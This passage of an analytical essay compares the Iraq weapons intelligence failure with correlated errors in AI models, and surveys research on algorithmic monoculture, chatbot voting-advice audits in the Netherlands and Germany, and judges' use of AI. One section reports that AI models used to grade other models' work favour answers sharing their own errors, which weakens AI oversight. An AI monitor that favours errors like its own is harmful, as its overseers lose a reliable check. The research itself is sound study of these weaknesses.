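The Iraq weapons failure was chiefly an error of fact. Most people who believed in the weapons would have changed their minds if they had known what was in Iraq. But the failure also involved the moral question of how much worse it is to miss a weapon than to invade a country that has none. When analysts assumed the worst without saying so, they partly answered that question on behalf of officials and voters.

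Some failures of honesty also had little to do with missing information. In late 2003 two CIA analysts pressed their managers to correct the agency's claims about biological and chemical weapons, and both said they were then told to leave their unit. A further Senate committee report in 2008 compared officials' speeches with the intelligence they had, and found several of the administration's claims about weapons unsupported (Crail 2008, *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*). The Silberman-Robb Commission had no authority to make that comparison (SourceWatch, *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*).

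The estimate also contained an argument against the war. Paul Pillar, who oversaw American intelligence analysis of the Middle East at the time, points out that, in the agencies' view, Saddam would probably neither attack the United States with such weapons nor pass them to terrorists unless an American invasion provoked him. An official could therefore have believed everything in the estimate about Iraq's weapons and still opposed the invasion. The Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) summarises Pillar's view that most so-called intelligence failures are really failures of leadership.

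### The reforms

U.S. intelligence agencies changed several procedures after 2003. Agencies that supply informants' reports for an estimate must now vouch for their sources' reliability, and CIA reports describe sources in more detail. Defense HUMINT began attaching warnings to reports from known fabricators. A 2004 law, prompted more by the September 2001 attacks than by Iraq, created a director of national intelligence and required the agencies to consider alternative explanations. Under written standards in place since 2007, analysts must also state how uncertain they are and why. Britain appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis.

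These changes address some causes better than others. Naming sources more clearly makes it easier to notice that three reports come from one man. An official devil's advocate is less promising, given what Nemeth found about appointed dissenters. The commission called such exercises an incomplete solution and wanted analysts to test alternatives throughout their work. New procedures also do little to help an analyst who expects to lose a post for admitting a mistake.

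Evidence that the reforms worked is mostly anecdotal. In 2007 US intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. This reversed their earlier view and at least showed that they could abandon an alarming assumption. They correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, but expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Nobody knows whether the old procedures would have done better or worse in these cases.

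An experiment by David Mandel and colleagues, published in 2018, tested one popular remedy more directly. They gave 50 British intelligence analysts an invented problem and asked half of them to use a standard technique for comparing rival hypotheses. The technique did not make their judgments more accurate. Averaging several analysts' judgments did improve accuracy, but these analysts had worked alone from reliable information. Averaging would not have helped if they had all believed Curveball.

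## Measurements of AI models: shared errors and their spread to people

Curveball misled several intelligence agencies at once because their analysts all relied on his reports. An AI model that many people consult could mislead them in the same way, and using several models would not help much if they all made the same mistakes.

### How to tell a shared error from a coincidence

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match on 82 per cent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency, which removes this expected overlap:

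(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

If the two models' results actually match on 91 per cent of questions, their error consistency is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The score is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when the models always fail on the same questions. Goel and colleagues' version also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes each model's confidence into account.

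*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. It covered more than 350 models, most of them from two public leaderboards. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the models' wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time. Each question has three wrong answers, so random choice among them would produce a match a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have more options, wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected from random choice.

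These baselines are probably too low, because some wrong answers are so much more tempting than others that even students who had never met would often choose the same one. But this alone doesn't explain why some pairs of models agreed much more than others. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and higher still between accurate ones. On Helm, having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.

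Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, even though they compared only models from different developers. One possible explanation is that better models fail only on hard questions, where all models fail in similar ways. But similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause.

### Models that check each other

Companies often use one AI model to check another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, including models from other families, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored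 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

A panel of judges doesn't solve this problem if its members make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families but were worth about two independent votes. Their tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. By Kohli's estimate, human annotators on the same questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so people also shared errors, though less than the models did. On one of the three sets of questions, the panel was right 90.9 per cent of the time when it was unanimous, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

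Users may be more reassured than they should be when AI advisers all agree. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that twenty independent advisers, each right 90 per cent of the time, would split with at least two on each side in about 61 per cent of cases. Their majority would still almost never be wrong. Someone who consults many advisers should therefore expect frequent disagreement. If a panel hardly ever disagrees, its members may be making the same mistakes, or the questions may just be easy.

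### Three forecasters worth little more than one

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured the forecasting errors that AI models share, then looked for them in people. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All the answers were known by the end of 2025. A forecast's error is the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

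The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. By the standard formula, the three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18 independent forecasters, though Spiro gives about 1.3. All three tended to overestimate how likely events were. The models may have learned some outcomes during training, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 27 per cent of questions that all three had answered correctly and with great confidence, and found a correlation of 0.78.

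However, forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even if they share no bias. Suppose two people forecast the chance that a coin will land heads, and each says 50 per cent, with independent random variation of typically 10 percentage points. Both forecasts are nearly always too low when the coin lands heads and too high when it lands tails, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.96. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the human range comes from an earlier study, whose questions may have been more predictable.

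People did much better than the models on the same questions, so bad luck doesn't explain all of the models' errors. The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of forecasts, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. Claude, the best of the three models, scored 0.161, while the Metaculus community scored 0.084. The community had some advantage, because its members could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models saw only the question and some background.

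Spiro looked for AI's influence on people in 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Between October 2022 and February 2023 or later, the community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards what eventually happened. After Spiro adjusted for the movement towards the actual outcomes, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was indistinguishable from zero.

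This is weak evidence that people resist AI's errors. If the true effect was as large as Spiro's estimate, the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting it. Many forecasters had been able to use ChatGPT for only about two months, and it was a weaker system than the ones Spiro used to define the bias. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the site reports their median forecast, which would hardly change if a minority of them copied an AI.

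Spiro also compared errors across five categories of question. Before ChatGPT, people and models made similar errors across the categories, with a correlation of 0.87. For example, both overestimated the chances of technological events by about 25 percentage points. The similarity disappeared afterwards, but with so few categories this could easily be chance. Spiro concludes that the models learned existing human biases from what people had written. This is plausible, but people and models were forecasting many of the same events, so a run of surprising failures in technology would have made both look too optimistic. If Spiro is right, an AI asked for a second opinion will often repeat a common prejudice that the person asking already holds.

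### Newer models

Much better models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in 2024. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested how well five models work out what a teammate wants or believes. GPT-5.4-mini misread teammates 32 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11 per cent. But when three copies of a model observed the same teammate, the chance that all three were wrong fell much less, from 16 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini to 9 per cent for Opus 5.5. Three independent observers as accurate as Opus 5.5 would all be wrong about 0.15 per cent of the time.

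Because these were copies of one model, the result applies most directly to several officials who use the same assistant. Recent studies have also found shared errors among different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed on a legal question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme answers, and were no more alike within a model family than between families.

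Beaumaster and Schrater also show that shared errors can be useful. Suppose two officials each judge correctly 80 per cent of the time. If an application fails when either of them makes a mistake, it fails 36 per cent of the time when their errors are independent and 20 per cent when they always err together. Shared errors are harmful when one official is meant to catch the other's mistakes, as with the two legislative chambers.

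### A better tool can make everyone worse off

Just as a good adviser can make a voting group less reliable, a good algorithm can harm the competitors who adopt it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved this for firms choosing between their own recruiters and a shared algorithm.

For example, two firms are each hiring one person. One applicant, Ann, is outstanding, and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm's own recruiter identifies Ann's talent 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiter. An algorithm that both firms can buy identifies it 85 per cent of the time. The firms choose in random order, and a firm that overlooks Ann hires someone else.

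| This firm uses | The other firm uses | This firm hires Ann | Either firm hires Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 45.5% | 91% |
| Algorithm | Recruiter | 55.3% | 95.5% |
| Recruiter | Algorithm | 40.3% | 95.5% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm improves its own chances of hiring Ann by buying the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both buy it, and each firm's chance of hiring her falls from 45.5 to 42.5 per cent. With two recruiters, the second could notice Ann if the first missed her, but with a shared algorithm, both firms miss her whenever it does. If the algorithm recognised her more than 91 per cent of the time, both firms would gain from using it.

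The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are small. In one, the loss is about 4 per cent, and in another, with three firms, the average value of a firm's hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some assumptions about how evaluators err, sharing an algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk there.

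Applicants may have more to lose than firms. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compares how often every decision-maker fails the same person with how often this would happen if their errors were independent. If three firms each wrongly reject 20 per cent of applicants, and their errors are independent, 0.8 per cent of applicants will be wrongly rejected by all three. If the observed figure is 4 per cent, the ratio is 5. In the paper's tests, training systems on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building them on the same foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on the method of adaptation.

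Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm can change who goes without a job but not how many people do. They think a better objection is that a shared algorithm loses the information that several different judgements would provide. A single tool that combines many algorithms could in principle restore this information, though they are unsure whether this is practical. Their reply about jobs works less well for courts, which don't have a fixed number of acquittals to grant. If a shared tool leads every court to reject an innocent person's appeal, this may not help anybody else.

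Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate real CVs, then simulated hiring with the ratings. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model instead, about 20 per cent got none, though some of these applicants were probably unsuitable. In another simulation, where each firm had one vacancy, firms did best with the newest models. These made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

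### Whether people take over the errors

A shared assistant can make people more accurate. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant available throughout. People with a strong model were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than a control group whose weaker model offered no forecasts. One of the strong assistants was told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. Its users were still more accurate than the control group, by 29 per cent when the researchers left out a question with extreme results, compared with 41 per cent for users of the better assistant. The researchers didn't consistently find that forecasts became more alike, but six questions give few chances to detect a shared mistake.

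People do worse with an assistant if they trust it on a problem it gets wrong. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business problems to 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. The model improved their work on most tasks. But on one problem that the researchers had designed to be beyond its abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

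Creative work provides an early example of how AI can help individuals while making a group's work less varied. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and better written, especially when the writer was less creative. But those stories were also more similar to each other. In a 2025 brainstorming study by Lennart Meincke and colleagues, nine people who had used ChatGPT each invented a toy and independently gave it the same name.

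Similar effects may occur in financial markets. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research showing that trading in hard-to-analyse firms became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. This would happen if investors had started to make the same mistakes, but interest rates and much else were also changing at the time.

### Moral and political advice

Researchers can measure whether moral advice changes people's minds, even though they have no answer key to score it against. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got different answers on different occasions. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers and then asked for the person's own judgement. People tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and most said they would have reached the same judgement without it. Inconsistent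 advice leads people to different judgements, but a more consistent adviser could lead a whole committee to the same one, and the members might believe they had decided independently.

Political advice can have a similar effect. In a 2025 study, Jillian Fisher and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans discuss political issues with chatbots that leaned left, leaned right or were neutral. People moved towards the chatbot's position even when it conflicted with their own party's. The researchers had biased the chatbots deliberately, so the experiment measures how much harm a biased assistant could do but not how biased ordinary assistants are. Audits of chatbots' voting advice measure that bias more directly.

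A shared adviser would narrow the range of people's values most if different models also agreed with each other more than people do. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues put questions from American opinion polls to several models. One OpenAI model expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time, although the public was sharply divided. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes, and found that the preferences of more capable models were more alike. Kim and colleagues cite a comparison on creative tasks in which different models' responses resembled each other much more than different people's did.

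Some of this agreement is harmless and intended by developers, such as agreement that torture for fun is wrong. Agreement is more worrying on questions that divide thoughtful people, or on new questions where nearly everyone may be wrong. A model could also spread one culture's habits to another. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found in 2025 that an AI writing assistant made Indian participants' writing more like Americans' writing.

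### AI that helps people agree

The best-known evidence that AI can improve group discussion comes from a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind. They trained a model to mediate small groups in Britain. Members wrote their opinions on a political question, and the model drafted a statement the group might support. Members then criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements incorporated the minority's criticisms while still reflecting the majority's view.

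The mediator worked with opinions that members had formed themselves, so it did not replace their judgement in the way an adviser might. But less division does not mean that a group has reached a better view, as the experiments on polarization showed. If thousands of groups used the same mediator, any slight tendency it had to favour certain compromises would affect all of them. The human mediators were ordinary participants, and professionals might have done better.

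A shared AI can also correct a mistake that many people hold. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory people had chosen themselves reduced their belief in it by about 20 per cent, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Moving everyone in the same direction helps when the model is right, and in this study researchers could check its claims against the evidence.

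### Different models, and judging before asking

An organisation that wants several AI opinions can look for models that err differently. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 was the third most accurate forecaster tested but the hardest to replace in the best combination, because its forecasts differed from the other models'. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that a statistical method for combining models' forecasts gave more weight to models with unusual errors, and that a model's accuracy barely affected its weight.

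Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family shared as many errors with the original judge as one from the same family. Hossain and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from mixing families, and retraining the same model from a different random starting point added only about a tenth of an independent judge. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found little usable diversity among models from 20 providers. Models sold under different brands may also have an undisclosed connection. On Helm, a Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced link between them.

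People may still be a better source of different errors than another model. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) found that adding people to a group made it much better at recognising emotions, while adding copies of GPT-4o helped little or not at all. Debate between copies does not seem to solve this, since *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that three copies of a model did no better after discussion than the average of their separate answers. An earlier study, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, found that showing two models the median human forecast made them 17 to 28 per cent more accurate, but averaging that forecast with the models' original ones worked better still.

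That result favours letting people and AI judge separately before anyone combines their answers. Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time and an AI 80 per cent, with independent errors. If the person always adopts the AI's answer, the decision is right 80 per cent of the time. If both judge separately, and a second person of the same ability settles any disagreement without knowing which answer came from the AI, the decision is right 82.6 per cent of the time. The second person needs to judge only 38 per cent of cases. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) likewise recommends procedures that either keep judgements independent or still work when they are not.

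Deciding before seeing an AI's suggestion makes people less dependent on it, but they may also ignore good advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them decide before they saw it. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them less. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues published an experiment with veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This could cancel out the benefit of a good AI for a radiologist working alone, but it is more useful on a committee because it preserves differences in judgement that can help a vote correct errors.

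## Audits of chatbots that advise voters

A committee can require its members to write down their own judgement before they consult an AI. Nobody can require this of voters, who ask chatbots for advice in private, but auditors can find out what advice the chatbots give.

### How an audit works

The Dutch websites StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which matched voters with parties long before chatbots existed, ask about 30 questions and compare the user's answers with the parties' positions. Their makers explain the method publicly, so anyone can check why a site ranked one party above another. An auditor makes up a set of answers, or takes a real voter's answers from a survey, and gives them to both a chatbot and a matching site. If the chatbot repeatedly recommends a party that fits the answers less well, it has a bias that users would be unlikely to notice, because each sees only one recommendation.

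The matching tool is an imperfect measure because its makers choose the questions, and different ways of counting agreement can put different parties first. The comparison also takes the voter's opinions as given. Naming a party that fits those opinions badly is a factual mistake, but a chatbot that never made this mistake would still send a bigot to the party that best shared his bigotry.

### Four chatbots, two parties

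The Dutch Data Protection Authority published an audit in October 2025, about a week before a parliamentary election. It compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, from three American companies, and Le Chat, from a French one, with StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report that the authority used 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500 profiles, which would be 100 for each of the fifteen parties. On either account, the parties seem to have had equal numbers of profiles.

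The authority's announcement, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), reports that one of the same two parties came first in over 56 per cent of cases, and in over 80 per cent for one chatbot. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) identifies them as the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, with 30 per cent of first choices, and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, with 25 per cent.

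If each party's typical voters fit that party best, an accurate adviser would have put those two first in only two of fifteen cases, or 13 per cent. Their popularity doesn't explain the difference. They were polling at 20 and 16 per cent, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025), so a chatbot that ignored the profiles and named parties in proportion to their support would have chosen one of the two 36 per cent of the time, much less often than the real chatbots did.

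The chatbots almost never put four of the parties first, even for profiles that matched those parties' positions exactly. One of the four, the Christian Democratic CDA, later won 18 of the 150 seats. The liberal party D66, which the chatbots also seldom put first, won the most votes.

This is a common-mode error, because chatbots from separate companies erred in the same direction. A voter who doubted ChatGPT's answer and asked Gemini could easily have got the same wrong party and taken it as confirmation. The bias varied in strength. If each chatbot handled the same number of profiles, and one named the two parties 80 per cent of the time, the other three averaged about 48 per cent. These averages don't show how often all four gave the same wrong answer for the same profile, which would be the most direct measure of their error correlation.

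Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots are statistical machines and may default to the main party on the user's side of politics as a safe choice. They may also fail to distinguish between parties with similar positions. But a party's prominence can't fully explain the recommendations, since the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

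Other reports also describe chatbots overlooking smaller parties. NL Times reported in March 2026 that the regulator had found chatbots ignoring local parties before the Dutch municipal elections. In the United States, CyberScoop quotes a complaint that chatbots name the Republican and the Democrat but leave out third-party candidates, leading voters to think only two people are running.

### Six thousand German voters

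Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used real people's opinions instead of invented ones. Their data covered 6,022 survey respondents who had reported how they voted in Germany's 2025 election. The respondents had placed themselves on 11-point scales for three issues (taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection against economic growth) and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza gave these positions and ratings to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, and asked which party each person should vote for.

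The study compared Gemini's choices with those of an "expert model", which takes the parties' positions from a survey of political scientists. For each issue, the model multiplies the distance between the voter and the party by the issue's importance to the voter, then picks the party with the lowest total. Suppose a voter is at 6 on taxes, 8 on immigration and 4 on climate, and rates their importance at 2, 5 and 4. A party at 6, 9 and 7 scores (0 × 2) + (1 × 5) + (3 × 4) = 17. Another at 4, 5 and 4 scores (2 × 2) + (3 × 5) + (0 × 4) = 19, so the first party wins. If the experts had put the first party at 10 on immigration, it would have scored 22 and lost. Gemini's choice could therefore differ from the expert model's because Gemini placed one party slightly differently.

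For just over half of the voters, Gemini chose a party closer to their stated views than the one they had voted for. It chose the same party for just over a third and a more distant one for about 12 per cent. The average gain was equivalent to being about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. After adjusting for other characteristics, Atkinson and Saproza estimated that the gain was 43 per cent larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32 per cent larger for the least educated than for the most educated. People who had reasonably decided not to study politics could get a better match with very little effort.

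Gemini's recommendation matched the expert model's for just under 70 per cent of voters, but many of its other recommendations were for the far-right AfD. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29 per cent of voters, and the expert model to 19 or 20 per cent. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2 per cent, against 5 per cent in the expert model, and hardly ever recommended the BSW, a small party that had split from Die Linke. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert model matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the free-market FDP. Gemini recommended the centre-left SPD to most of the voters whom the expert model matched with Die Linke. As in the Dutch test, the mistakes were usually between neighbouring parties.

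When Atkinson and Saproza asked Gemini about everyone again, it gave 85 per cent of people the same party as the first time, and the parties' totals hardly changed. Asking twice might therefore reveal a random error, but not the lean towards the AfD.

The advice could help most of the people who followed it and still distort an election. Gemini matched individuals to parties better than their own votes did, but its total for the AfD was 9 or 10 points from the expert model's figure. About 15 per cent of the sample said they had voted for the AfD, which is only 4 or 5 points from that figure. (Some respondents may have concealed an AfD vote. The party actually won 20.8 per cent, which is closer still to the expert model's figure.) Gemini's total was probably further off because voters' departures from the best match partly cancelled out, unlike Gemini's.

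Three issues are also a narrow basis for choosing a party. Someone who wants much less immigration may refuse to vote for the AfD because he considers it a danger to democracy. Graham and Svolik found that some Americans will give up policies they like to punish an undemocratic candidate, and advice based only on policy leaves out such concerns. This could explain part of the gap between people's votes and the expert model. It is a poor explanation of the gap between the expert model and Gemini, since both worked from the same answers.

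The Dutch authority wants companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. Based on the German figures, this would remove the bias but also take a benefit away from people with little interest in politics, who rarely use matching sites. The Dutch interior ministry's memo *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026) notes that the ministry has no powers to forbid or regulate AI voting aids, some of which had shown nonexistent parties to voters in municipal elections. A chatbot like Germany's Wahl.Chat, which relies on party manifestos and tells users when a party hasn't addressed a question, may be a better compromise, though its answers would need an audit too.

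### How many people ask

Relatively few people seem to ask chatbots how to vote. Before the Dutch election, *Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?*, by de León, Votta and colleagues, reported a survey of 1,220 people. One in ten said they were likely to ask an AI for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, 13 per cent said they might, and 77 per cent said they were unlikely to. Among people under 35, 17 per cent said they were likely to. The survey measured intentions rather than actual use, and advice on election issues covers much more than choosing a party.

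In October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, the Pew Research Center asked 5,273 American adults about their use of AI chatbots for election information. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of these users (about 3 per cent of all adults) wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, while 71 per cent were checking something they had heard or read. Some people may be reluctant to admit asking for advice. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 American adults, 63 per cent were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

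In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several voters said they used chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. A chatbot's mistake could do more harm in these races, because voters have fewer sources to check it against and a few hundred votes may decide the result.

ChatGPT told one of these voters, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. But Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried would usually name a party if pressed, and McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots recommended candidates in the midterms. A chatbot can also influence a voter without naming anyone. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it might select facts that support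 the way a person already leans, leaving them more confident but no better informed. Because voters lean in different directions, this need not favour any party, but it would make chatbots less useful for correcting voters' mistakes.

No published study seems to have traced ordinary chatbot advice to actual votes. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) tested a chatbot designed to give balanced information. It taught people where the parties stood but did not change their opinions of them. Chatbots can change opinions when they are instructed to persuade, as Hause Lin and colleagues showed in experiments published in 2025. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the effects in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. These experiments measured stated preferences, and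 most people who ask a chatbot for advice are not using one instructed to promote a candidate.

### What a bias could do to a result

As a rough illustration, the change in a party's vote share is the share of voters who ask a chatbot, times the share of those who follow its advice, times the bias. The German audit suits this calculation better than the Dutch one because its sample resembles an electorate, whereas the Dutch profiles seem to have given every party equal weight. The table assumes a bias of 10 percentage points in a party's favour, about the difference between Gemini and the expert model for the AfD.

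| Voters who ask | All follow the advice | One in three follows it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 1.7 points |

The first row is close to the American figure for 2026, and the second is close to the share of Dutch people who said they were likely to ask a chatbot. The calculation assumes that all the chatbots lean the same way. If their biases differed, the effects would partly cancel out.

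A change of 0.3 points would not affect most elections, but it could matter in a close one, as in 2025, when D66 finished only about 0.3 points ahead of the PVV. Such a change would be very hard to detect, since even Pew's survey had a margin of error of 1.5 points. The lack of evidence that chatbots have moved votes is therefore only mildly reassuring.

Small parties near an electoral threshold have the most to lose. In Germany's 2025 election, the BSW won 4.98 per cent of the vote and got no seats because it needed 5 per cent. Suppose 3 per cent of voters follow a chatbot that never names such a party, and 5 per cent of those voters would otherwise have voted for it. The party then loses 0.15 percentage points, several times the margin by which the BSW fell short. If the BSW had entered parliament, the CDU/CSU and SPD, which formed the government, would not have had a majority.

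## Surveys and incident reports: AI used by judges, legislators and officials

A judge or minister who follows a chatbot's advice can settle a matter for many other people, while a voter who follows it changes only one vote. Judges and officials also have to check each other's work. If they consult the same AI, an error in it could affect both a decision and its review.

### How many judges use AI

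In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60 per cent of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4 per cent used one weekly or daily, according to the university's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*.

With so few replies, a random sample loses much of its advantage. About 69 of the 112 judges who replied used AI. If none of the 390 who didn't reply used it, the figure for the whole sample would be 14 per cent, and if they all did, it would be 91 per cent. The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but the researchers' margin of error of 9 percentage points allows only for chance in sampling. Judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply, and some who use it may not have wanted to say so.

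The answers also depended on the question. The legal technology site LawNext reports that 38.4 per cent of the judges had never used any of the listed tools at work, but 50.9 per cent said they didn't use AI when the researchers asked about particular tasks. Some judges probably don't count the AI features of an ordinary legal database as AI. Legal research was the most common use, at 30 per cent. Only 1.8 per cent, or about two judges, said they used AI to make decisions, and 4.5 per cent said they used it to inform decisions. But research influences decisions too, since a judge can't follow a precedent that the search missed.

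A few products accounted for most use. The AI research tools in Westlaw, a legal database, were the most common at 38.4 per cent, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6 per cent. If appeal judges used Westlaw's tools at that rate, independently of each other, about a third of three-judge panels would include at least two users. This estimate is rough because only six appeal judges replied. Lawyers also use Westlaw, so a judge may check a brief with the same tool the lawyer used in writing it.

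Courts shared a few databases long before AI, but these mostly supplied the text of cases and left readers to interpret it. AI tools also summarise and interpret the cases. When Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested such tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis in 2024, between 17 and 33 per cent of the answers were wrong or cited sources that didn't support them. Both companies have since updated their tools.

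A third of the judges allowed the people working in their chambers to use AI, 38 per cent prohibited or discouraged it, and 24 per cent had no official policy. Several weren't sure what their staff did. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI for its own version, which cited 11 cases, 10 of them fake.

Figures from other countries are less systematic. In a survey that UNESCO published in 2024, 44 per cent of 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other court workers from 96 countries had used AI for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had given them guidelines or training. In Canada, the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a 98-day trial in which 22 volunteer judges used AI assistants to revise text, translate and look up legal provisions. Of the 19 who answered the final survey,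 89 per cent wanted to keep the tools, and none reported that AI had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that AI had no influence, because most people who followed ChatGPT's moral advice in Krügel's experiment thought they would have reached the same judgement without it.

All the Quebec assistants ran on one Microsoft platform. Partway through the trial, a platform update changed how the assistants behaved, and the court's team had to stop and retest everything. Human assistants can also become less reliable, but the assistants of 22 judges are unlikely to all do so at the same time.

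### Court orders with invented sources

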